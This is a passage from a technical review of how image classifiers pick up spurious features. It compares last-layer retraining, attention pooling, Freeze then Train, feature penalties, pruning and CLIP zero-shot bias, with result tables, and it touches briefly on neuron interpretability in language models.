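which is an ordinary last layer on the original neurons, with weights Aᵀw. The autoencoder gave the classifier no ability that a last layer lacks; it only made good weights easier to find. Had the encoder mixed the features nonlinearly, as in the example with entries c·s and s, no choice of A would have helped. In ResNet-50 the gain of more than 21 points must therefore come from mixing that linear weights can undo.

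The last row of the table, which Darbinyan and colleagues call an upper bound, can be exceeded. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% with an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, by fitting the last layer with equal groups and an ℓ1 penalty. The 82.9% figure therefore underestimates how much of the bird information was linearly readable. The remaining errors could come from nonlinear mixing, noise, or bird features that the encoder never learned, and a linear test can't distinguish these causes.

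Separation alone does not easily explain why, for ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the autoencoder's whole code, including the background part, did about six points better than one trained on the original neurons. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the encoder happened to lose some of the spurious information. The gain might also come from the code changing the scale of different directions, which can affect the fit, as in the whitening experiments.

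The experiment used encoders that had not trained on the biased data, so it shows how general-purpose encoders represent birds and backgrounds. Le and colleagues' skin-lesion network had trained on the biased images. Their balanced set is small and partly artificial, which makes it hard to judge whether the features mixed in that network's neurons are as easy to separate.

### Suppressing a feature that shares a direction

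When two features share a direction, deleting one damages the other. Samanta and colleagues measured this in their small network, which represents 16 features with four numbers. In one set of models, they placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along a single axis. Removing that axis removed B but also raised the mean squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046. Shrinking the weights that reconstruct B from the four numbers left the error for A unchanged.

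The second method resembles last-layer retraining, because the encoder still represents the feature. To test how well B survives, Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the output for B to stay near zero. Each output adds a constant, called the bias term, to a weighted sum and replaces any negative total with zero. After training, the total for B was almost always negative, and the output ranked an input with B above one without it only 50.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. Restoring the old bias term, a single number, raised this to 81.5%. The recovery was partial, since at a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

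Restoring the bias term failed when the encoder trained at the same speed as the output layer. It gave 50.1%, and B's contribution to the four numbers had almost vanished. The length of B's vector in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0025 even when Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs. It stayed at 0.2 when they repeated this with B set to zero in every input.

Their explanation is that B was independent of the other features, so its trace in the shared numbers could only disturb the other outputs. If those outputs respond linearly and the rest of the network stays fixed, the added loss is

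(σ²/n) · vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, v is B's direction in the compressed vector, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training shrinks the parts of v that disturb those outputs and leaves the rest alone.

This suggests that a similar pressure could weaken an encoder's background features when it is trained on balanced data, where the background is independent of the label. Training on biased data would tend to keep those features because they help predict the label. However, Samanta and colleagues tested only independent features in small synthetic models, and they say that real models and dependent features remain open questions.

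They also imposed the shared axis in the main experiments. When the network learned its own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. This rose to 116 of 240 when the two features rarely occurred together. But making them occur together less often also changed how common each feature was, so rare co-occurrence may not fully explain the increase.

Something similar to the hidden output seems to happen in real language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of them appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

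### Neurons with one main job

For some years, most researchers who study the insides of language models assumed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Many therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to split the activations into a larger set of cleaner features. Several studies in 2026 challenge the assumption that neurons mix concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce.

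In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the figures depend on the chosen thresholds, such as how many weak activations to count.

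A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this with experiments on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had either one kind of role or one that dominated, though some mixed unrelated roles. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token, or piece of text, fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This limits how simple the overall computation can be, but it doesn't test the 90% estimate, which concerns what each neuron does.

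Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, measured what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds in unrelated contexts, such as text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the Gospel of John, but it adds the name "John" in both.

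These findings are compatible with the mixed neurons in the skin-lesion network, because the studies measure different things. An image network's last layer takes the strength of each neuron's response as input, so what activates the neuron matters there. A neuron that fires for both lesions and patches could always push the score in the same direction, so it would appear unmixed by the output measure.

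The language-model studies also look for *unrelated* concepts, whereas a spurious feature is by definition correlated with the label in the training data. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata treats the hats as related to the neuron's main job, but someone who wanted a classifier to recognise Trump regardless of clothing would call the same neuron entangled. Similarly, a neuron for gulls that also responded to the sea could be counted as having one main job. Even a network in which 90% of neurons have one main job could therefore mix core and spurious features in many of them.

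The evidence from image networks is divided as well. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* instead found that principal components explained AlexNet, another early image network, more completely than single neurons did and were easier for people to understand. AlexNet also applies an activation function to each neuron, so such functions don't guarantee that features line up with neurons.

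The proportion of neurons that favour the core feature does not reliably indicate robustness either. Barsbey and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on coloured digits, one with a high learning rate and one with a low one. In the high-rate network, 55.4% of the neurons ended up responding more to the digit than to its colour, compared with 85.9% in the low-rate network. Yet across their experiments, high learning rates generally made networks more robust to spurious features. A few spurious neurons with large weights can affect the score more than many core neurons with small weights.

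## How much bias remains after the last layer is retrained?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that deep feature reweighting (DFR) with pretrained encoders performs almost as well as the best methods that train the whole network. In Le and colleagues' skin-lesion network, DFR mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Measuring the remaining bias requires a reference, such as the same network trained on data without the spurious correlation. In experiments with such a reference, retraining the last layer closes between just under half and nearly nine tenths of the gap between the original network and the reference.

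### An accounting on Dominoes

Chew and Wang trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on a version of Dominoes in which each image pairs one of ten kinds of object with one of ten digits. The object determines the label. Each kind of object has its own usual digit and appears with it 95% of the time. These ten pairings have 4,180 training images each, and the other 90 have 24 each. They then retrained different parts of the network on 1,000 balanced images. The table gives the core effect percentage (CEP) of the predictions, which is high when swapping the object changes the output much more than swapping the digit.

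| Network | CEP |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| New last layer (DFR) | 81.6% |
| New last layer and one extra layer before it | 83.0% |
| New last layer and last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New last layer and attention module | 95.2% |
| Standard training without the correlation | 95.6% |

The correlation lowers the CEP by 25.7 points. Retraining the last layer recovers 11.7 of those points (46%) and leaves 14.0. This means that before retraining, swapping the digit moved the output about 43% as far as swapping the object did. After retraining, it moved the output about 23% as far, compared with about 5% in the reference network.

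How much bias remains depends on the measure. Chew and Wang also drew heatmaps of the areas that contribute to each prediction, and measured the share of heat on the object's half of the picture. That share was 66.8% after standard training, 70.0% after DFR and 91.0% in the reference network, so by this measure DFR closed only 13% of the gap. The CEP is better evidence of what the network uses, because it is measured by changing the picture.

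### Weighting places instead of averaging them

To keep global average pooling from merging the core and spurious signals, Chew and Wang's remedy, *deep attention reweighting* (DAR), replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

h = a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + … + a_P A_P

Here A_p is the list of 512 activations at place p, and the weights a_p add up to 1. Average pooling is the special case where every weight is 1/P. For the earlier map with s at the top and c at the bottom, weights of 0.05 and 0.95 give 0.05s + 0.95c, while average pooling gives (c + s)/2.

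The weights have to differ from picture to picture, because a bird can be anywhere in the frame. A small attention module calculates them in four steps:

1. It compares several learned vectors, called queries, with the activations at every place. A query scores high where the activations resemble the pattern it has learned.
2. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the activations.
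3. It uses the results as new queries, now adapted to the picture, and repeats the first two steps.
4. It averages the results over all queries and passes them to the last layer.

The module does this several times in parallel, with different learned transformations of the activations. It receives no information about position, so it can identify the core feature only by its activations. Only the module and the last layer are trained on the balanced images, and the convolutional layers stay fixed.

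With this module, the CEP reached 95.2%, almost the same as in the reference network. When Chew and Wang trained the module to predict the digit instead, the CEP was 6.1%. The fixed feature maps therefore contained both features in a form the module could separate.

Extra capacity alone does not explain the gain. The last convolutional layer has more parameters than the attention module, but retraining it along with the last layer reached only 85.7%. The module also had no advantage over DFR on Colored MNIST, where shape and colour overlap completely, as expected if it works by selecting regions of the image.

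The gains in accuracy are smaller. The next table gives the average accuracy over the minority groups for networks that started from random weights.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | DAR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 82.2% |
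| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |

(Spuco-Animals contains two kinds of bird and two sizes of dog. Spawrious contains computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In both, the background is the spurious feature. The versions of Waterbirds and CelebA have equally common classes, so the figures are not comparable with those in earlier sections.)

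On every dataset, retraining the last layer contributed more than the attention module did, accounting for 57% to 86% of the improvement from standard training to DAR. On Waterbirds, group DRO, which trains the whole network, did better than both methods. Better pooling cannot add bird features that the encoder lacks, and an encoder trained from random weights probably lacks many of them.

The networks in the first column had the 1,000 balanced images added to their training data. On Dominoes, this raises the number of minority images from 2,160 to about 3,060. The table therefore compares different uses of the same data, and DFR may have improved the network it started from by more than the difference between the columns. If the network with a CEP of 69.9% also trained on these images, the same applies to the accounting above.

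### Why entanglement does not explain the whole remainder

The last layer could have fallen short for reasons other than pooling, so the attention module's success doesn't show that pooling accounts for all 14.0 remaining points.

One factor is the size of the balanced set, which has 1,000 images to fit 5,120 weights. That may be too few to find weights that cancel the digit, even if the pooled vector allows them. The attention module learned from the same images, so they were enough once the features were easier to separate. But this doesn't show how well a last layer would do with 50,000 images.

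Regularisation and noise in the encoder can also preserve some of the bias, as in the earlier examples with a background neuron.

Finally, the encoder may have learned the core feature poorly. The CEP is a ratio, so a weak core signal lowers it even if the spurious signal stays the same. For example, if swapping the object moves the score by 0.9 and swapping the digit moves it by 0.2, the CEP is 82%. If the encoder represented the object twice as strongly, the CEP would be 90%, even with the digit's effect unchanged.

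The accuracy on Dominoes suggests that this happened. With the attention module, the network's predictions depended on the digit barely more than the reference network's did, yet its accuracy on the minority images was only 79%. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) reports 93% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on the same ten kinds of object, with a digit in one corner that did not predict the label. The images and training differ, so the two accuracies are only roughly comparable, but the 14-point difference is large.

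*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) gives a clearer case. In the training images, one digit always appeared with a car or a cat, and another with a truck or a dog. To get every training label right, a network needs only the digit and the difference between a vehicle and an animal. On test images with all combinations of digit and object, the trained network relied on just those two features. When a dog appeared with the digit for cars and cats, the network called it a cat 99% of the time.

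| | Correct label | Vehicle or animal correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| DFR | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on the objects alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

Refitting the last layer closed about half of the gap in the first column. Among pictures that the refitted network correctly sorted into vehicles and animals, it chose the right member of the pair about 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the reference network. The encoder had learned the part of the core feature that the digit did not supply, but had learned the rest badly. Du suggests that the missing information may have been lost in the intermediate layers. The network may also never have learned it, since it could fit the training data without it.

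### Retraining with plenty of clean data

Tsoy and Konstantinov avoided the problem of the small balanced set. They built a clean version of each dataset, in which the spurious feature does not predict the label, and a biased version, in which it agrees with the label more than 99% of the time. They then trained networks in parallel. For example, they trained an encoder and its last layer on the biased pictures while training another last layer, attached to the same encoder, on the clean versions. The last layer trained on clean pictures had as many examples as the encoder and adapted to it throughout training.

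The table shows error rates on clean test pictures for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The two middle rows follow from the shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of ten kinds of object, here with a digit blended into one corner as the spurious feature.

| Encoder trained on | Last layer trained on | Waterbirds | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
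| Clean data | Biased data | 2.2% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Biased data | Clean data | 7.4% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Biased data | Biased data | 18.2% | 19.4% | 25.3% |

Replacing the biased last layer with a clean one closed 67% of the gap on Waterbirds, 80% on CelebA and 76% on CIFAR-10. With other architectures, and with networks trained from random weights, the share was mostly between 62% and 89%. These shares are higher than the 46% on Dominoes, as we would expect if a small balanced set accounts for part of the remaining gap on Dominoes. However, these experiments also use different data from the Dominoes experiment and measure errors rather than CEP.

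In the same table, adding a biased last layer to the clean network raises error by at most 0.8 points, which suggests that nearly all of the bias lies in the encoder. This differs sharply from the previous result, but the two are compatible because most of the error arises only when both parts are biased. On Waterbirds, the biased last layer alone adds 0.1 points and the biased encoder alone adds 5.3, but together they add 16.1. A biased encoder represents the spurious feature strongly, and a last layer trained on biased data then gives that feature a large weight. A clean encoder represents the core feature strongly, so the last layer relies mostly on that. Last-layer retraining therefore measures how much of the error can be repaired in the last layer, which may be far more than the last layer caused.

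The clean encoder may look better here than it would elsewhere. It was trained on clean versions of the same pictures used to train the biased last layer, so its features may already have fitted those labels almost perfectly.

The remaining gap can also grow even as the percentage closed rises. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the clean last layer closed 64% of the gap at a correlation strength of about 94%, and 81% at about 99%. But the original gap grew from 5.2 to 14.1 points, so the remaining gap grew from 1.9 to 2.7 points.

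For the pretrained ResNet-18, retraining both the encoder's final block and the last layer closed about 95% of the gap on all three datasets. Retraining the final block therefore closed most of the gap that remained after retraining the last layer alone. This does not prove that the core feature had reached that block intact, because the block could have learned new features from so much clean data.

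### Reading the earlier layers

If an encoder computes the core feature and then discards it, a classifier that also uses the earlier layers should outperform one that uses only the final feature vector. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) tested this with a ResNet-50 in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of all layers at once, using balanced data and a penalty that tends to remove unhelpful features. They then kept the features with the largest weights and fitted a new classifier to them on balanced held-out images.

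| Worst-group accuracy | Final feature vector (DFR) | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gain on CelebA is modest, and the gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs. On Waterbirds the extra features made the results worse, perhaps because they gave the classifier more ways to overfit. Most of the features the method kept came from late layers. Together, these results are weak evidence that the encoders lose core information before the last layer, and they suggest that any loss is small.

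When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, the method kept more from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from few examples, changing the usual background noise lowered accuracy by 5–8 points for classifiers that used the first block of a twelve-layer ResNet, and by about 10 points for those that used its final output. Early layers therefore contain the spurious feature too, although it may matter less there.

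Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, trained classifiers on one layer at a time and found larger differences. On Colored MNIST, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the final feature vector by 16.8 points when both classifiers had plenty of data without the training correlation. The gain was only 1.1 points for a vision transformer. These differences are somewhat exaggerated because Uselis and Oh picked the best layer after seeing the results. Using an earlier layer can help even on coloured digits, where the attention module could not improve on DFR because colour and shape occupy the same parts of the image. Shape may be easier to extract from the earlier layer.

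Their Waterbirds results show how a shortage of data can look like a loss of information. When fitted on the whole validation set, a classifier on the layer before the final one had a worst-group accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for one on the final feature vector. With 3% of that data or less, earlier layers were ahead by 5.7 points. Both layers must contain the information, but a classifier can learn to use it from fewer examples in the earlier one.

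Uselis and Oh also got better results from earlier layers when they fitted the classifiers on the original biased training images and used a validation set only to choose the layer and settings. Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA. They suggest that the final features are too specialised to the training images, possibly because the network has memorised minority examples. In support, they found that the distance between training and test images of the same minority group, relative to the distances among the training images, changed most at the final layer. Memorisation is a different problem from entanglement, and using fresh held-out data partly avoids it.

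### Several spurious features at once

Each additional spurious feature gives the last layer another direction to cancel and splits the balanced data into smaller groups. Two classes and k binary spurious features make 2^(k+1) groups, so a balanced set of 1,000 images has 250 images per group with one spurious feature, 125 with two and about 31 with four.

Last-layer retraining still helps when there are two spurious features. In Chew and Wang's experiments on UrbanCars, where the background and an object beside the car are both misleading, DFR raised minority-group accuracy by 14.1 points and beat group DRO by almost five. Adding the attention module raised it another 2.6 points. But the retraining set has to be balanced for both cues, because Li and colleagues, who made the dataset, found that correcting for one shortcut can make a network rely more on another.

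The final feature vector falls further behind earlier layers when data is scarce. On MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several shortcuts, Uselis and Oh found that it performed 6.3 points worse than the best earlier layer when they used the whole validation set. When they used 3% of the set or less, the gap was 27.0 points, far larger than on Waterbirds or the ordinary CelebA.

Some bias also remains in large pretrained models. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a correction that does not change the pretraining. On UrbanCars, it reduced the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination of cues from 45.2 to 9.4 points.

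### Finding the fault in a given model

These experiments suggest an order of tests for a network that fails on a minority group:

1. Swap the spurious part of some test pictures and keep the core part. If the scores hardly move, the errors have another cause, such as a rare class or a difficult group.
2. Train the same kind of network on data without the correlation, if such data exist. The difference between the two networks is the gap to explain.
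3. Refit the last layer on held-out data twice, once with the training proportions and once with equal groups. An improvement in the first fit points to overfitting in the old last layer. In the experiments of Hill and colleagues, most of the benefit came from better balance, so the second fit should show how much of the gap reweighting can close.
4. Repeat the balanced fit with a quarter and a half of the data, and with several penalty strengths. If accuracy is still rising with the amount of data, the encoder is not yet to blame for the remainder.
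5. If accuracy has levelled off, test the refitted classifier on pictures without the spurious part, such as birds on grey. Good results there and poor results on complete pictures suggest that the encoder mixes the two features. Poor results on both suggest that it represents the core feature badly, although an unfamiliar grey background can also cause some errors.
6. Fit classifiers to earlier layers, and to the last feature maps before pooling, with the same balanced data. An improvement means that the core feature was easier to read before the final steps. If there is none, the encoder may never have learned the feature well.

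On Dominoes, the third test recovers 11.7 points of CEP and the sixth recovers another 13.6, so pooling is the most likely cause of the remaining bias. Only the fourth test could show whether more balanced data would have let the last layer cancel the digit without changing the pooling.

The second test is often impossible with real-world data. For example, nobody can collect images of malignant lesions with coloured patches if doctors never put patches on them. Without a reference network, researchers can still measure how much a new last layer helps, but not what share of the bias it removes.

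A good result in the third test does not prove that the encoder ignores the spurious feature either, and *BiasFlow* (2026) warns against reading high worst-group accuracy that way. The background is still as easy to decode from the encoder's features as before, so fitting another last layer to biased data can bring the bias back.

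## What can be done about bias inside the encoder?

Retraining the last layer on balanced data leaves the spurious feature in the encoder, and it cannot supply core information that the encoder lacks. Some methods therefore change the encoder, or transform its output before the last layer. Most of them reach higher worst-group accuracy than standard training. But last-layer retraining does too, with little compute, so it is more useful to compare these methods with a standard encoder whose last layer has also been retrained, as Izmailov and colleagues did for group DRO.

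### How much of the gain survives a new last layer

*BiasFlow* tests a penalty that pulls the groups within each class together. Let μ(y, s) be the average feature vector of the training images with label y and spurious value s. With C classes and d entries in the feature vector, training minimises

(classification loss) + 20 · (1/C) Σ_y ‖μ(y, 1) − μ(y, 0)‖² / d

On Waterbirds, for example, the penalty moves waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water towards the same average. It needs a group label for every training image. The table shows worst-group accuracy without and with the penalty.

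| Dataset | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 43.9% → 54.6% | 80.6% → 81.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 49.1% → 50.6% | 81.3% → 85.4% |
| CelebA, smiling (sex and age spurious) | 40.3% → 53.9% | 73.9% → 75.7% |
| UrbanCars | 56.7% → 82.7% | 78.1% → 83.9% |
| Waterbirds | 79.0% → 83.2% | 91.3% → 91.4% |

The penalty's average gain is 11 points with the original last layer and less than 3 with a retrained one. Retraining the last layer without the penalty therefore achieves most of the same improvement. On UrbanCars, the gain of almost six points is much larger than the variation between runs, so the encoder probably did improve on that dataset.

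The penalty may do more to keep the bias from returning. *BiasFlow* froze encoders trained on CelebA and fitted new last layers to the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy for an encoder from group DRO fell from 86.3% with its own last layer to 40.7% with the new one, close to the 40.0% for an encoder from standard training. A linear classifier also predicted a person's sex about equally well from both encoders (92.5% and 93.2%). This suggests that group DRO's advantage on CelebA lies mostly in its last layer, since an encoder that represented sex much more weakly should have resisted the biased fit better. Adding the penalty to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy with the biased last layer to 64.1% and lowered the classifier's accuracy for sex to 72.2%.

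This protection is limited. When standard training on the biased data resumed for 30 epochs, worst-group accuracy for group DRO with the penalty fell from 88.0% to 44.4%. The penalty is also hard to apply to small groups. Computing a fresh average for a group requires at least two of its images in a batch. Otherwise the penalty uses a stored average, which may be out of date. A batch of 128 CelebA images contains about one blond man on average.

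An earlier method, EnD (Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, 2021), also acts on features directly. It adds terms to the loss that draw together the features of images with the same label and separate the features of images that share a spurious value. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for EnD. On handwritten digits whose background colour agreed with the label 99% of the time, EnD scored 96.0% and standard training scored 88.9%. On photographs whose type of distortion agreed with the label 95% of the time, EnD scored 36.6% and standard training scored 47.2%. Neither comparison includes a retrained last layer.

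### Freezing features before training

In the experiments so far, the core feature determined every label. Real labels contain mistakes, and Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) show in *Freeze then Train* that these mistakes can stop standard training from learning the core feature well. They call disagreement between the core feature and the label *core noise*, and disagreement between the spurious feature and the label *spurious noise*. On Waterbirds, core noise is 0% and spurious noise is 5%.

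Their theory uses a linear network that predicts a number y. In the training data,

y = (core signal) + ε_core

(spurious signal) = y + ε_spu

where the two errors are independent and have standard deviations η_core and η_spu. The best prediction gives the core signal a weight α and the spurious signal a weight 1 − α, with

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

The network therefore favours whichever signal is less noisy, even though only the core signal will remain useful.

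Suppose the encoder outputs just this weighted sum. In balanced data the spurious signal is pure noise, ε_spu. A new last layer can multiply the sum by 1/α to restore the core signal to full strength, but this also amplifies the noise. The added squared error is

((1 − α)/α)² · η_spu² = η_core⁴/η_spu²

The unavoidable error is η_core², so the total error is (1 + η_core²/η_spu²) times the best possible. Ye and colleagues prove that this is also an upper limit for wider encoders after long training, provided core noise is smaller than spurious noise. If core noise is half the spurious noise, the error is at most 25% above the best possible. When core noise is larger than spurious noise, they prove a lower limit that grows with the same ratio.

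Their remedy, *Freeze then Train*, keeps some features out of reach of the labels:

1. Take a pretrained encoder and find the directions in which its feature vectors vary most across the training images. This step uses no labels.
2. Freeze these directions as a share p of the final feature vector, usually a quarter.
3. Train a second copy of the encoder in the standard way to supply the remaining entries.
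4. Retrain the last layer on held-out data without the spurious correlation.

The method needs only class labels for training, but balancing the data for the last step requires knowing the spurious feature. The finished network is also twice as large.

Ye and colleagues retrained the last layer of every network in their comparison, so the comparison tests what their method adds to last-layer retraining. They flipped a share of the Waterbirds labels in both the training and the retraining data, and measured accuracy on correct labels. The table shows accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds instead of the worst of the usual four groups, because wrong labels make those groups unreliable.

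| Core noise | Standard training | Freeze then Train | Frozen ImageNet features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

Standard training becomes harmful at about the point where core noise exceeds the 5% spurious noise, as the theory predicts. But with 10% noise, the frozen features do slightly better alone than combined with trained ones. The method therefore does better on Waterbirds because it preserves the bird features already learned during ImageNet pretraining. On CelebA, where training on the dataset matters more, the average gain was only 0.3 points.

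The evidence is stronger on Dominoes, where Freeze then Train averaged 78.1% accuracy in the worst group across 25 combinations of core and spurious noise, about four points more than standard training. The method also beat standard training on three collections of images from unfamiliar sources, by 2.3 to 2.8 points on average. It can only preserve features that the pretrained encoder already has, so it helps little when training starts from random weights.

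Noise did much more harm to methods that give extra weight to misclassified examples. At 10% core noise, Just Train Twice scored 78.6% even with a new last layer. CVaR-DRO, which concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, scored 77.8% both on average and on the worse background. That is the share of landbirds in the standard test set, so the network probably labelled every bird a landbird.

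### Guidance from a broader category

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses training data with no minority examples. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, the labels could equally well describe the bird or the background. The paper resolves this ambiguity with the *superclass*, the broader category to which all the labels belong, which in this case is "bird".

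Their network compresses each picture into a list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the picture from it, with a penalty that encourages the numbers to be independent. The list has a relevant part and an irrelevant part, each with its own classifier. To decide what belongs in which part, Liu and colleagues use CLIP, a pretrained network that matches pictures with text. CLIP produces a map of the regions that make a picture match "a bird". Training minimises

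(class loss, relevant part) + (class loss, irrelevant part) + a₁ · (reconstruction and independence loss) + a₂ · (mismatch with CLIP's maps) + a₃ · ‖w_rel‖²

The relevant classifier should depend on the regions in CLIP's map, and the irrelevant one on the rest of the picture. Only the relevant classifier makes predictions after training. The method needs class labels and the name of the superclass, but no group labels. Liu and colleagues avoid prompting CLIP with "waterbird" and "landbird" because its output may depend on the background.

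The last term spreads the weights w_rel over many relevant features, in case some of them are spurious too. Suppose c and s are independent after training, each +1 or −1, and we do not know which is the core feature. Predicting with one of them gives a mean squared error of 0 if it is the core feature and 2 if it is not. Predicting with their average gives 0.5 in both cases. Liu and colleagues prove a more general version for a linear model, where the best strategy for the worst case is to discard irrelevant features and use as many different relevant ones as possible.

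They report the clearest advantages where new groups appear at test time or the spurious correlation is very strong. But the method trains the encoder and the classifier together, so one cannot tell from its accuracy alone which part improved. Its guidance also does not help when the spurious feature is inside the object, such as a person's sex in a photograph of a face, because the feature then falls in the relevant region. In that case, only the spreading of weights offers any protection.

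### Pruning a trained network

De Moura Matos and colleagues leave all the weights of a trained network unchanged and look for neurons to switch off. Each neuron or filter i gets a number mᵢ, which starts at zero. The neuron's output passes through unchanged if mᵢ is at least zero and becomes zero otherwise. The procedure, called BISE, then works as follows:

1. Attach an extra classifier to the encoder and train it to predict the spurious feature.
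2. Adjust the numbers mᵢ to minimise (reweighted classification loss) + γ · I(b̂, b), where I is the *mutual information* between the extra classifier's predictions b̂ and the true spurious values b. It measures how much the predictions reveal about those values.
3. Keep training the extra classifier as the set of active neurons changes, so that it continues to find whatever spurious information is left.

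The reweighted loss gives a majority example the weight 1/(Cλ) and a minority example (C − 1)/(C(1 − λ)). With ten classes and λ = 0.99, these weights are about 0.1 and 90. The method uses the biased training set but needs a spurious label for every image in it. It trains only 3,840 numbers for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights.

On digits with coloured backgrounds at λ = 0.99, pruning raised accuracy from 88.9% to 96.1%. The reweighted loss alone gave 96.0%, so the mutual-information term mainly increased pruning. On CelebA, pruning removed about two thirds of the network and raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 76.5% to 89.7%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 80.4%, but only to 67.9% without a validation set for choosing among the pruned networks.

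The comparisons for digits, distorted photographs and CivilComments include no standard network with a retrained last layer, so retraining that layer might have produced the same gains as pruning. Switching off a neuron that feeds directly into the last layer has the same effect as setting its last-layer weight to zero. On CivilComments, pruning has no clear advantage over retraining the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues reached 78.8% by retraining the last layer of a network trained with the same recipe, and LaBonte and colleagues reached 81.8% in their own set-up.

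Pruning also fails when the original network has learned too little. At λ = 0.999, the digit network was at chance (10.0%), and pruning raised accuracy only to 15.7%. Training the pruned network further raised accuracy to 60.5%. On the distorted photographs, pruning helped at λ = 0.95 and 0.98 but not at 0.99 or 0.995. With two misleading background colours, accuracy on images where both were misleading rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%.

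Pruning did not erase the spurious feature either. A new classifier fitted on unbiased data could predict the background colour with 97.6% accuracy before pruning and 82.1% afterwards.

### Text embeddings as a last layer

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that they turn a picture and its caption into similar vectors, called *embeddings*. CLIP can therefore classify *zero-shot*, without labelled examples for the task. To sort birds, one encodes the phrases "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and picks the phrase whose embedding is closer to the picture's.

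If t_water and t_land are the two text embeddings, scaled to length 1, and e(x) is the image embedding, the choice depends on the sign of

(t_water − t_land) · e(x)

The difference between the text embeddings takes the place of the last-layer weights w, so the same two faults are possible as in an ordinary classifier. The image encoder may mix features of the bird with features of the background, or the text embedding for "waterbird" may point partly towards water, since captions of waterbirds often mention water.

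Zero-shot CLIP can be strongly biased. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds and found worst-group accuracies between 44.5% and 50.3%. They also tested it on generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. In the ten most affected occupations, accuracy differed between the sexes by 55 to 74 percentage points. CLIP recognised male lawyers far more often than female ones, but recognised legal secretaries of both sexes. Yeo and colleagues found no significant bias for hair colour on CelebA, so the bias depends on the task.

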